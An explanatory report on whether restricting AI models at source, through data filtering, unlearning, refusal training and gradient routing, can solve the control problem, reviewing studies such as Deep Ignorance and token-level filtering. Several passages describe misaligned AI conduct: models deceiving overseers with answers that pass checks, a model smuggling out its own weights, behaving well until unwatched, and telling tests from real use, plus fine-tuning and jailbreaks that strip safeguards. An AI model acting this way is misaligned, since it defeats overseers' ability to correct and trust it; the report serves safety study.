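# Whether restricting what AI models are trained to do at source can solve the control problem

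## What is the control problem, and where can an AI system be restricted?

The control problem is how to ensure that a highly capable AI system does what people intend and stays correctable, meaning that people can still change it or shut it down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term familiar in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the problem has since become a practical one for AI companies and the governments that regulate them. They can restrict a system in two broad places, at source or in deployment. A restriction at source is a limit that developers build into a model during training, through its data, training objectives or design. A deployment control is a limit placed around the finished model, such as a filter on its answers, a rule about who may use it, or monitoring of what it does. Some people hold that only restriction at source can control advanced AI, while others think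 that deployment controls backed by law can do so.

AI models are hard to restrict partly because of how developers make them. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on learned numbers called weights. Engineers don't write the weights themselves. They use a training procedure that adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples until the model's outputs fit. The model therefore has no line of code that someone could delete to remove its knowledge of explosives, for example. Anyone who wants to limit the model has to change what goes into training, train it further, or add safeguards around it.

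### Misuse and misalignment

Harm from a capable AI system can start with its user or with the system itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, calls these misuse and misalignment. In misuse, a user deliberately tells the system to do something harmful that its developer did not want. The paper's example is a hacker who gets help attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system itself acts against the developer's intent, even if the user means no harm. For example, a model might give its human overseers confident answers that pass their checks, even though the model "knows" the answers are wrong.

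Shah and colleagues deliberately use the word "know" broadly, to include even a bias the model absorbed in training. They exclude plain mistakes, such as an AI agent burning out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Other writers use "misalignment" more loosely, for any case in which a model pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend. The looser sense is easier to apply because an outsider can often establish what a model did and what its developers wanted, but can rarely establish what the model "knew".

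Misalignment and misuse need separate treatment because reducing one risk can increase the other. A model that faithfully does what its user asks appears aligned, but it is also useful to a malicious user. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though techniques that avoid this are possible in principle. Real cases may also involve both dangers. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious outsider to help smuggle out its own weights.

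### What a system can do and what it wants

Bostrom himself used "control problem" to refer only to misalignment. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, explains it through the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer wants an employee to carry out the employer's wishes but the employee may have different ones. A developer who builds a very intelligent AI has the same problem with the AI. Monitoring its behavior helps little, because a clever enough system could behave well until it no longer needed to.

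Bostrom divided the remedies into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what the system can do, through boxing (reducing its contact with the outside world), incentive methods (arranging its surroundings so that cooperation is in its interest), stunting (limiting its faculties or information) and tripwires (secret tests that lead to a shutdown). Motivation selection shapes what the system wants, through direct specification (coding in rules or values), domesticity (goals that concern only a small part of the world), indirect normativity (a procedure for working out the right values) and augmentation (taking a creature whose motives are already good and making it smarter). Bostrom did not think any one method would prove best. *Superintelligence 14*, the group's summary of the chapter's second half, recommends looking for the best set of methods for the situation.

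The writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, saw the control problem as an ordinary engineering problem. He said that if people dislike an AI's decisions, they will reprogram it. He assumed that the system can be corrected and that someone is in a position to correct it.

Bostrom's division between limiting capabilities and shaping motives does not match the division between source and deployment. Capability control can happen at source, when a developer leaves a dangerous subject out of the training data, or at deployment, as with boxing. Stunting can happen at either stage, since a developer can withhold information during training or run the finished system on slow hardware. Most work on motivation happens in training, but a company running a finished model can also place standing instructions in front of every conversation, which steer the model's behaviour without changing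 its weights.

*Superintelligence 13* also raises a doubt about capability control in either place. A boxed or stunted system may only delay the problem, because a less careful developer's unrestrained system can overtake it. The summary adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a restrained AI might be almost as useful as a free one, or useful enough to help people reach a more stable position. The doubt applies to every kind of restriction at source, because such a restriction limits only the models of developers who adopt it.

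### From raw data to daily use

This section uses one example, a general-purpose language model and its knowledge of virology, to show who can intervene and when. Virology is dual-use because the same knowledge can help people make vaccines or weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides the life of such a model into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release.

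The developer and its data workers first gather text from across the internet, clean it and remove duplicates. At this stage they can also use data filtering, removing material on chosen subjects, such as virology papers, before the model learns from it. The developer and whoever assembled the collections it draws on decide what to remove, without input from users.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from that huge collection. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer has to settle the model's size and architecture by this stage. A government or computing company that controls access to chips can also affect who trains a large model. If the developer later decides that the virology filter was too loose,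 applying a stricter one from the beginning means paying for pretraining again.

Pretraining yields a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how it behaves through worked examples and practice on tasks, with rewards that may come from human ratings or automatic checks of the answers. Developers use this stage for refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a dangerous virus. They can also attempt unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from the model. Another company may then fine-tune the model for its own product, such as a medical assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a small amount of new data, and it may add restrictions or weaken existing ones.

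The restrictions described so far are all in the model's weights. Whoever builds the model into a product can add others. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing. The builder may add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier can block a virology answer that the model would have given. The builder also decides which tools the model can use and whether to run it in a sandbox, which stops it from acting directly on the outside world.

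At release, the developer decides who gets access to the model and what kind of access they get. It can keep the model in-house, admit only vetted users, sell access through an online interface, or publish the weights. Once people are using the model, the operator can watch for suspicious patterns of requests, close accounts, require a human to approve consequential actions, and update the model when a fault appears.

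Developers can act against both dangers at both ends of this sequence. To counter misuse, Shah and colleagues propose training the model to refuse harmful requests, along with monitoring and restricted access. To counter misalignment, they propose trying to train a model that has no harmful aims, then monitoring it and limiting its access in case the training has failed, much as a security team would treat an insider it does not trust.

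### What changes when the weights are public

The weights of a closed-weight model stay on computers that the developer controls, and every request goes to those computers, so the developer can inspect the request, block it, or change the model that handles it. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself.

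A downloaded model is a complete working copy, and it runs on hardware that the developer cannot see. Filters and classifiers are separate programs, so the person running the copy can leave them out. Restrictions in the weights come with the copy, but that person can fine-tune the weights to remove them. One capable team can also strip out the safeguards and upload the altered version, which people without that skill can then download. According to Tse and colleagues, the controls change hands roughly as follows.

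| Control | Weights kept by the developer | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Developer decides before training | Developer decides before training, with no chance to revise it in copies already downloaded |
| Refusal training | Developer can repeat and improve it | Anyone with the weights can train against it |
| Filters and safety classifiers | Developer, or the company running the service | Whoever runs a copy can switch them off |
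| Checks on who the users are | Developer | Hosting platforms and businesses, for the copies they handle |
| Monitoring for abuse | Developer sees the requests | Nobody sees them all |
| Corrections | Developer updates the model for every user | Each user chooses whether to adopt an update |

Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models must do more before release. They also want a stricter test of danger, in which developers judge a model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract after modifying it, because its behavior as shipped is a poor guide to that. Z.AI's release of its model GLM-5.3 in 2026 shows one way of acting on this. Citing dual-use risks, the company first had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A staged release gives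 the developer time to find problems, but no control over the model once the weights are public.

The contrast between open and closed models is less sharp than it looks in the table. Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced groups, at least until one of them shares its work. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can still set conditions on the copies they carry. Closed weights can leak or be stolen. Competitors can also copy part of a closed model's ability by distillation, training a smaller model on the larger one's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this can speed the spread of advanced capabilities.

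The argument for restriction at source based on open weights is, for now, mostly about misuse. The framework by Tse and colleagues covers misuse and accidents but deliberately omits loss of control, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than keeping them closed. One could object that a downloaded model also escapes the monitoring that might have caught it misbehaving, and they promise to add the category if evidence appears.

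### What developers can restrict at source

Restrictions at source come in three kinds, which limit what a model knows, how it behaves, or what sort of system it is.

Data filtering and unlearning limit what a model knows. Tse and colleagues explain the reasoning behind filtering, which is that downstream users cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. These methods do not make the model less willing to help. If a user or a search tool supplies the missing text, on virology for example, the model may well be able to work with it.

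Refusal training limits a model's behaviour without removing its knowledge. The same is true of training on human ratings and of adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it to withstand the attacks. Limits on behaviour matter for both dangers because developers hope the methods that teach a model to refuse to help a criminal can also teach it to be honest and accept correction.

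A developer can also restrict the design of the system itself. It can build a system that answers questions and stops, which Bostrom called an oracle, instead of an agent that uses tools to pursue goals over long periods. It can also keep the model small, or choose a design whose workings people can verify. These restrictions mainly address misalignment. They are also the hardest to maintain at the source, because much of what makes a model an agent is "scaffolding", the ordinary software that connects it to memory, a browser and a computer. Someone else can add scaffolding to a model that its developer meant only to answer questions.

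Developers have to make all these choices before they know where the model will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) approaches this difficulty from traditional safety engineering, as practised on aircraft and medical devices. Downstream safety examines a system in its setting and starts from hazards, the situations that could lead to harm. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the danger is mostly to the workers who service the robot, so the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they come near. Upstream safety examines a general-purpose model's capabilities, such as whether it could help someone make a bioweapon, largely without considering any setting.

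This is close to the distinction between source and deployment, but not identical. McDermid and colleagues count input filters as upstream because the model's developer can supply them, but a filter is a deployment control whoever supplies it. Their comparison does show a disadvantage of acting early. Car engineers sometimes analyse a component with no particular vehicle in mind, and in the experience of McDermid and colleagues this is harder than analysing an actual design, because the work has to cover every possible use. A developer who filters virology out of the training data faces the same difficulty, since the filter restricts a hospital laboratory as much as a would-be attacker. An access rule can restrict only the attacker, provided the operator knows who is asking.

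### Four versions of the claim

People who say that limits on AI must be built in during training could mean any of four things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

1. Restriction at source is enough against misuse. If so, a developer could hand a properly limited model to anyone, weights included, and nobody would get seriously dangerous help from it. Evidence that outsiders can cheaply restore the missing knowledge, or the missing willingness, counts against this.

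2. Restriction at source is enough against misalignment. Training or design would yield a system that pursues no unintended aims, and monitoring would have nothing to catch. The trouble lies in finding out, because an aligned system and a well-disguised one would both do well in tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found it increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

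3. Restriction at source is necessary. Other controls may be needed too, but no combination of them works without it. This could hold for open-weight models and fail for closed ones, or hold for one danger and fail for the other.

4. Restriction at source is one useful layer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes this line when it recommends combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. The usual name for the approach is defence in depth: several imperfect safeguards together, so that one failure is not enough to cause harm.

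People disagree about how well safeguards need to work. McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional safety engineering may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, while developers report that jailbreaks succeed in tens of percent of tests. Jailbreaks are ways of phrasing requests that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. McDermid and colleagues say that whether the gap is alarming depends on the context of use.

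The claim about layers depends on the layers not all failing together. McDermid and colleagues name training data as the most obvious shared weakness, since two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. A safety classifier trained on the same data as the model it guards could miss the requests that the model fails to refuse.

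## Can filtering the training data keep dangerous knowledge out of a model?

Data filtering lets a developer limit what a model knows before training begins. If it works, the model should have no dangerous knowledge to reveal, even if someone removes its refusals. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after the model has learned it, has so far given weaker protection because a little further training usually brings the knowledge back.

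Filtering is mainly a defence against misuse. Experiments since 2025 show that it can keep specialised knowledge out of small models, but that they can still use that knowledge when someone puts it in the prompt. Researchers disagree about how well filtering would work on the largest models.

### How developers filter training data

The developer first chooses a subject and decides what it includes. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so people or a strong AI model label a sample as dangerous or harmless. The developer uses this sample to train a classifier, usually a much smaller model, which scores every document in the collection for how likely it is to be dangerous.

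Next the developer sets a threshold and acts on everything that scores above it. It can delete whole documents, or keep a document and mask the flagged words so that the model does not learn to produce them. Finally it trains a model from scratch on what remains, because an existing model would already have learned from the flagged material.

A filter can miss dangerous text or remove harmless text. Recall is the share of dangerous text that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed text that is dangerous. Lowering the threshold for removal raises recall, because the filter removes more text, but usually lowers precision.

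Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and 1% of it, or 10 billion tokens, is dangerous. A filter with 95% recall removes 9.5 billion dangerous tokens and leaves 500 million. If its precision is 50%, it also removes 9.5 billion harmless tokens, about 1% of the harmless text. The developer could lower the threshold for removing text until recall reached 99%, leaving 100 million dangerous tokens. If precision then fell to 10%, the filter would remove about 89 billion harmless tokens, or 9% of the harmless text. Much of this would probably be ordinary science, the harmless text most similar to the dangerous text.

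Whether 500 million leftover tokens are too many depends on how much a model learns from scattered fragments, and the developer can only find that out by training one.

A classifier's test results can also be a misleading guide to how well its filtering will work. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study at the AI company Anthropic, compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best method on artificial test documents was to ask a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge each one. This was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the researchers tried it as a second check behind a cheaper classifier. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that the artificial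 documents did not resemble real ones closely enough, and they ended up using the cheaper classifier alone.

### A model trained without the biology of weapons

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public test of filtering. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, carried it out with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team trained several language models from scratch, using the same design but different data. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The study appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

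WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test written by experts, measured the models' knowledge of the science behind biological threats. Its questions are harmless in themselves, but they stand in for knowledge that would be too dangerous to put in a public test.

The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the target subject. Documents containing at least two of the terms went on to the second stage, a classifier. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

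O'Brien and colleagues compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter removed every document that the word list flagged, 8% to 9% of the total, without using the classifier. The weak filter did the same for most of pretraining. In a shorter final phase with more scientific text, it removed only the documents that the classifier also flagged, about 5%, and replaced them with documents that the classifier had cleared.

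Both versions were designed to remove more than necessary. On labelled test documents, the word list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. Precision fell to 44% when the test included web pages. It was probably much lower on the real training data, because more than a third of the test documents were about the target subject, compared with very little of the web.

The table gives the scores O'Brien and colleagues report. In the "answers hidden" version, the researchers check which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it the options side by side. General ability is an average over four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

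| Model | Biology test, answers shown | Biology test, answers hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Guessing at random | 25% | 25% | |

Filtering brought the models down to roughly the level of guessing when the answer options were hidden, but when the options were shown, the weak filter removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may be test-taking skill. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, but the filtered models may still have found subtler clues.

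General ability barely changed, although the strong filter lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by nearly two points. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the study, describes the team's surprise that removing nearly a tenth of the data did so little damage. The result left them more worried about filtering too little than too much.

For an open-weight model, filtering also has to keep working after someone fine-tunes the model to restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on papers from the excluded field, for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but were still below the unfiltered model's at the end.

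The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. Circuit breaking's protection disappeared after a small amount of the same fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles removed it, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as the best post-training safeguards.

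That is a large relative gain, but 10,000 steps is not many. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good training material. Making the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need. EleutherAI therefore claims "resistance" to tampering and avoids the word "robustness". It does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited high-quality data, but hopes it will be enough against people who have little, which would not include a government with its own weapons scientists.

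O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models falsehoods. They had an AI model rewrite the biology papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the last phase of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. They suspect that text resembling biology, even when wrong, helped the models guess.

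### Information supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filtered model can use the missing material when someone supplies it. They had Claude write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 paper abstracts on the filtered subject. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert, but easy for one who had the abstract. The models answered them both with and without the abstracts.

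The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. They had never learned this part of biology, but they could still read about it and answer questions. A model with a search tool can do much the same if the search finds the right page.

Circuit breaking did better on this test, because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. O'Brien and colleagues got the best protection overall by combining it with filtering. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

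How much this matters depends on what the model adds. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues argued in a footnote that the danger was limited, since a person who can find the documents with a search tool can also read them without an AI model. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot that summarises papers, but less convincing for an agent that can plan a project, write the code and work through the failures. O'Brien has since abandoned it because, by late 2026, AI agents had proved a great help even with work O'Brien already knew how to do. If a model mainly contributes skilled labour, withholding facts from it gives less protection than it used to.

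The same weakness has a use in closed-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave dual-use knowledge out of the weights and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for vetted users. A vetted vaccine researcher, but not an anonymous user, would get a model that could read the virology literature. Filtering would then be part of an access rule, which depends on the company keeping control of both the database and the model. This also does nothing about dangerous documents that users can find themselves.

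### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is crude. If an article about growing vegetables in water mentions *E. coli* in a single sentence, the filter must either discard the whole article or let that sentence through. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because the models they could afford to train were too small to show any dangerous ability worth measuring. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related field. Medical text was spread thinly through the training data, and only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens. When they classified whole documents, they flagged 18% as medical, but about half of the tokens in those documents had nothing to do with medicine.

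Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford began with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, and looked for tokens that activated the medical features. They trained a small classifier on the results, using the words on both sides of each token. They then tried masking, which keeps the medical tokens as context but does not train the model to predict them, and removal, which replaces them with a blank marker.

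Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. Their written answers were often nonsense, and one model gave bullying and social media as the causes of botulism, a form of food poisoning, in adults.

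For the largest models, Rathi and Radford report a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000 times with token removal and about 30 times with document filtering. To calculate it, they measure how well a filtered model predicts medical text, then estimate how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict that text equally well. A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model needed 7,000 times as much computing as an unfiltered one to reach the same skill with medical text.

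The 7,000-fold slowdown applies only to medicine, so training the filtered model did not take 7,000 times as long overall. An attacker also wouldn't need 7,000 times the effort to restore the missing knowledge, because an attacker who already has medical text can teach it to the model directly, without repeating the inefficient original training. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text, undoing token removal took about 13 times as much data as undoing a leading unlearning method, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much.

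Filtering also has to start early and use good labels. Rathi and Radford found that starting 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective. When they deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors weakened the filter a lot. Lowering the threshold for removing data can make up for a poor classifier, but it also weakens the model's other abilities, though less so in larger models.

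### Does a model need to know a danger to refuse it?

One objection to filtering is that it may make a model harder to control. A model has to recognise a dangerous request to refuse it, and it might fail to do so if its training data never covered the subject. It might also give confident nonsense, as in the botulism example. On this view, it would be better to teach the model about the danger and then how to respond.

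Some of the evidence on filtering comes from work on toxic text, such as abuse and hate speech. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that combines filtering with rewritten versions of harmful text and examples of refusals. O'Brien and colleagues report that Maini's team and another group both found that models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to attack than models that had seen the harmful text, even after both kinds of model had safety training. O'Brien and colleagues also tested Maini's models and found that filtering did not reliably make them harder to fine-tune for harm.

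Rathi and Radford got a different result when they trained their models to refuse common health questions but still answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. But the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The objection therefore held for document filtering but not for token removal, even though the subject and training data were the same.

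Rathi and Radford think that their models learned to separate familiar material from unfamiliar material, which is easy when an entire subject is missing. Toxic text is harder to recognise this way because it is mostly ordinary words. Their explanation also implies that such models will struggle to draw distinctions within the missing subject. Small models trained with token filtering could tell medicine from other subjects, but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse everything in the missing subject, but would struggle to teach it to refuse one part and discuss another.

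O'Brien and colleagues suggest a broader explanation based on the difference between knowledge and propensities. Knowledge of a laboratory technique is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A propensity is a tendency, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, that doesn't depend on any particular fact and that a model can pick up from almost anywhere. The explanation fits the results so far, but the researchers offer it as a hypothesis and haven't tested it directly.

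If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering is better suited to misuse than to misalignment, because removing a few documents may not prevent a propensity such as a tendency to deceive. Filtering could still deny a misaligned model some useful knowledge. Chen and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. They hope this would make models less able and less inclined to do such things. The distinction drawn by O'Brien and colleagues supports the first hope more than the second.

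### Do results from small models carry over to the frontier?

All of these models are small by the standards of 2026. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to make theirs competitive with others of the same size, and they skipped the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Optimism about filtering the data for larger models rests mostly on Rathi and Radford's finding that both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. If that trend continued, filtering would work better on frontier models than it has in any published experiment.

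Rathi and Radford give reasons why it might not continue. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter, or from a few more in its prompt. Good labels may also become harder to get. The AI models that labelled their data were far more capable than the ones they trained, but a company building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to do the labelling. Their fine-tuning tests also suggest it might not continue, because larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, relative to the computing spent on pretraining, to recover the missing knowledge.

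The study by Chen and colleagues is closer to commercial practice, and its effect was smaller. In what they call a medium-sized model, accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so they describe the drop as a 33% reduction in the model's lead over guessing. They found no significant loss in other subjects at that filtering threshold. More aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, and they leave open how precisely a filter can separate harmful material from the rest.

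Anthropic later looked into filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons and decided against relying on it. Removing only the text directly about weapons had little effect on what its models could do. A filter broad enough to make a difference would probably have cut a wide range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists. The company also expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research with tools. It preferred safety classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new way around them.

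This is the most direct evidence about frontier models, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic has not said how thorough its filters were, how much related knowledge the models lost, or whether it replaced the deleted text with harmless biology. Replacing the text could matter a good deal, because in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, putting cleared scientific documents back in left the model's score on academic knowledge almost unchanged. Anthropic may have run into a limit of filtering in general, or only a limit of the filters it tried.

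Companies may also be able to avoid part of the trade-off. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train one filtered model for the public, then teach a copy of it the missing material and offer that copy only to trusted users. This would be fairly cheap for the developer, which already has the material and doesn't need to train from scratch. The approach gets harder with many subjects and many kinds of user. Anthropic considers it prohibitively expensive to train a separate frontier model for each combination, so it has begun to study removable modules.

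WMDP-Bio and medicine may also be poor stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. WMDP-Bio tests facts, but making a weapon also takes planning, practical skill and troubleshooting. A model could fail the test and still be useful to someone who supplied the facts. Medicine is a large field with a distinctive vocabulary, whereas the dangerous part of virology uses much the same words as the rest of virology. A classifier that can separate medicine from biology may therefore not separate a vaccine study from a weapons study. Rathi and Radford accept that dual-use information is hard for this kind of filter.

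Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences, provides some evidence that filtering can fail badly. Its developers left out data on viruses that infect humans. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that a short round of fine-tuning that used little compute restored the model's ability to predict these viruses' sequences. They also found signs of relevant knowledge in the model before any fine-tuning. Related viruses are similar enough that a model can infer much of what it was never shown.

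Wei and colleagues say that Evo 2's predictions are too weak and unreliable for anyone to turn into a weapon easily. To show that filtering had not removed the knowledge, they compared Evo 2 with a different model trained on unfiltered data, not with an unfiltered version of Evo 2. It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models, which learn about a virus from what people have written about it. But the underlying worry still applies to them, because developers have to remove more data when a model can infer more from what is left.

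O'Brien has become more cautious, saying in late 2026 that *Deep Ignorance* was too optimistic and should have put more weight on the finding that filtering is not enough for open-weight models. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a while, then fail as models improve. In O'Brien's view, the lasting solution would be a model that resists both learning dangerous material and reasoning about it when someone supplies it, but nobody yet knows how to build one. Meanwhile, open-weight developers have started to use filtering in major releases, as Moonshot did in 2026 when it left cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

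Some critics argue that even a perfect filter would be redundant. A model with no dangerous knowledge in its weights could still look it up, so the developer would need another way to stop it, such as refusal training or monitoring. If those methods worked, the developer would not need the filter. This argument has some force for closed-weight models, though it assumes that the other methods work nearly all the time. It is much weaker for open-weight models, because anyone running a copy can remove those safeguards but would still have to find the missing knowledge and put it back.

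A developer could settle much of this by training two frontier-scale models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and comparing how much each helps with realistic tasks when it has search tools. Few groups outside the large companies could afford this. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*, and a single frontier model costs hundreds of times as much. The large companies have the money but publish little about how they train their models. OpenAI, for example, has said that it filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" out of the data for the open-weight model it released in 2025. According to EleutherAI, neither OpenAI nor any other company that reports such filtering has explained how it filtered the data, how much it removed or what difference this made. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that the companies keep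 quiet for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright claims.

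## Can dangerous knowledge be confined to a part of the model that can be removed?

Data filtering lets some dangerous text through because some of it is mislabeled, and each filtered model is trained on one fixed set of subjects. A developer who wants to permit or withhold four subjects independently needs 16 models, one for each combination, all trained from scratch. Fifteen subjects would require 32,768 models (Nardo, 2025, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*).

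Gradient routing is meant to fix both problems. The developer trains the model on all the data, including dangerous text, but steers what it learns from the dangerous text into a reserved set of weights. The developer can then keep those weights for the full model or delete them, which should leave a model close to one trained on filtered data. In experiments on models of up to 5 billion parameters, this has worked about as well as filtering, and better when many labels were missing. It doesn't stop a model from reading the missing material later or inferring it.

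### How a mask decides which weights learn

In training, a language model predicts the next token of a passage. The training program then calculates the loss, a number that is higher the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. From the loss it calculates the gradient, which shows, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

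new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

If a weight's gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. Gradient routing adds a mask, usually 0 or 1, that multiplies the gradient:

new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient

A weight with a mask of 0 still helps predict the passage but does not change in response to it. For a passage labelled as virology, the developer sets the mask to 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for the rest. The model can use all it has already learned about language and chemistry to predict the passage, but only the reserved weights store what is new in it.

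*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and showed that it also affected text nobody had labelled. In one model, the researchers routed only the word "California", and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became tied to the same part of the model. In a larger, 0.7-billion-parameter model, they routed 20 virology tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". They deleted the reserved weights, used a little ordinary training to repair the damage to the rest, and then retrained the model on two biology passages. Its loss was still higher than before the deletion, and the increase was nearly six times as large on biology text as on ordinary web text. Excluding the 20 tokens from the calculation changed the result little.

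Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Their explanation is that the reserved weights first learn virology from the labelled passages. That knowledge then helps the model predict unlabelled virology passages, so its errors on them are small and the other weights have little left to learn. This requires the reserved weights to be active on unlabelled text. An older design that used only one module at a time did not show the effect.

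A commenter on Nardo's essay doubted that absorption would work, giving about a 63% chance that the whole network would still learn substantially more of the unwanted material than a filtered model would.

### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much dangerous knowledge leaks into the rest of the model. Their version, selective gradient masking, reserves one of the 32 attention heads (which carry information between tokens) and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 neurons in every layer. Only these reserved weights learn from text labelled as dangerous. On text known to be harmless, they switch the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model in the usual way. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

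They first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for dangerous knowledge, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. When 20% of it was unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the model ended up with as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which means less than 1% had leaked. A model trained on filtered data would have learned from all 144 million. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower in larger models. This counts against the commenter's prediction, at least for small models and a subject as easy to recognise as a foreign language.

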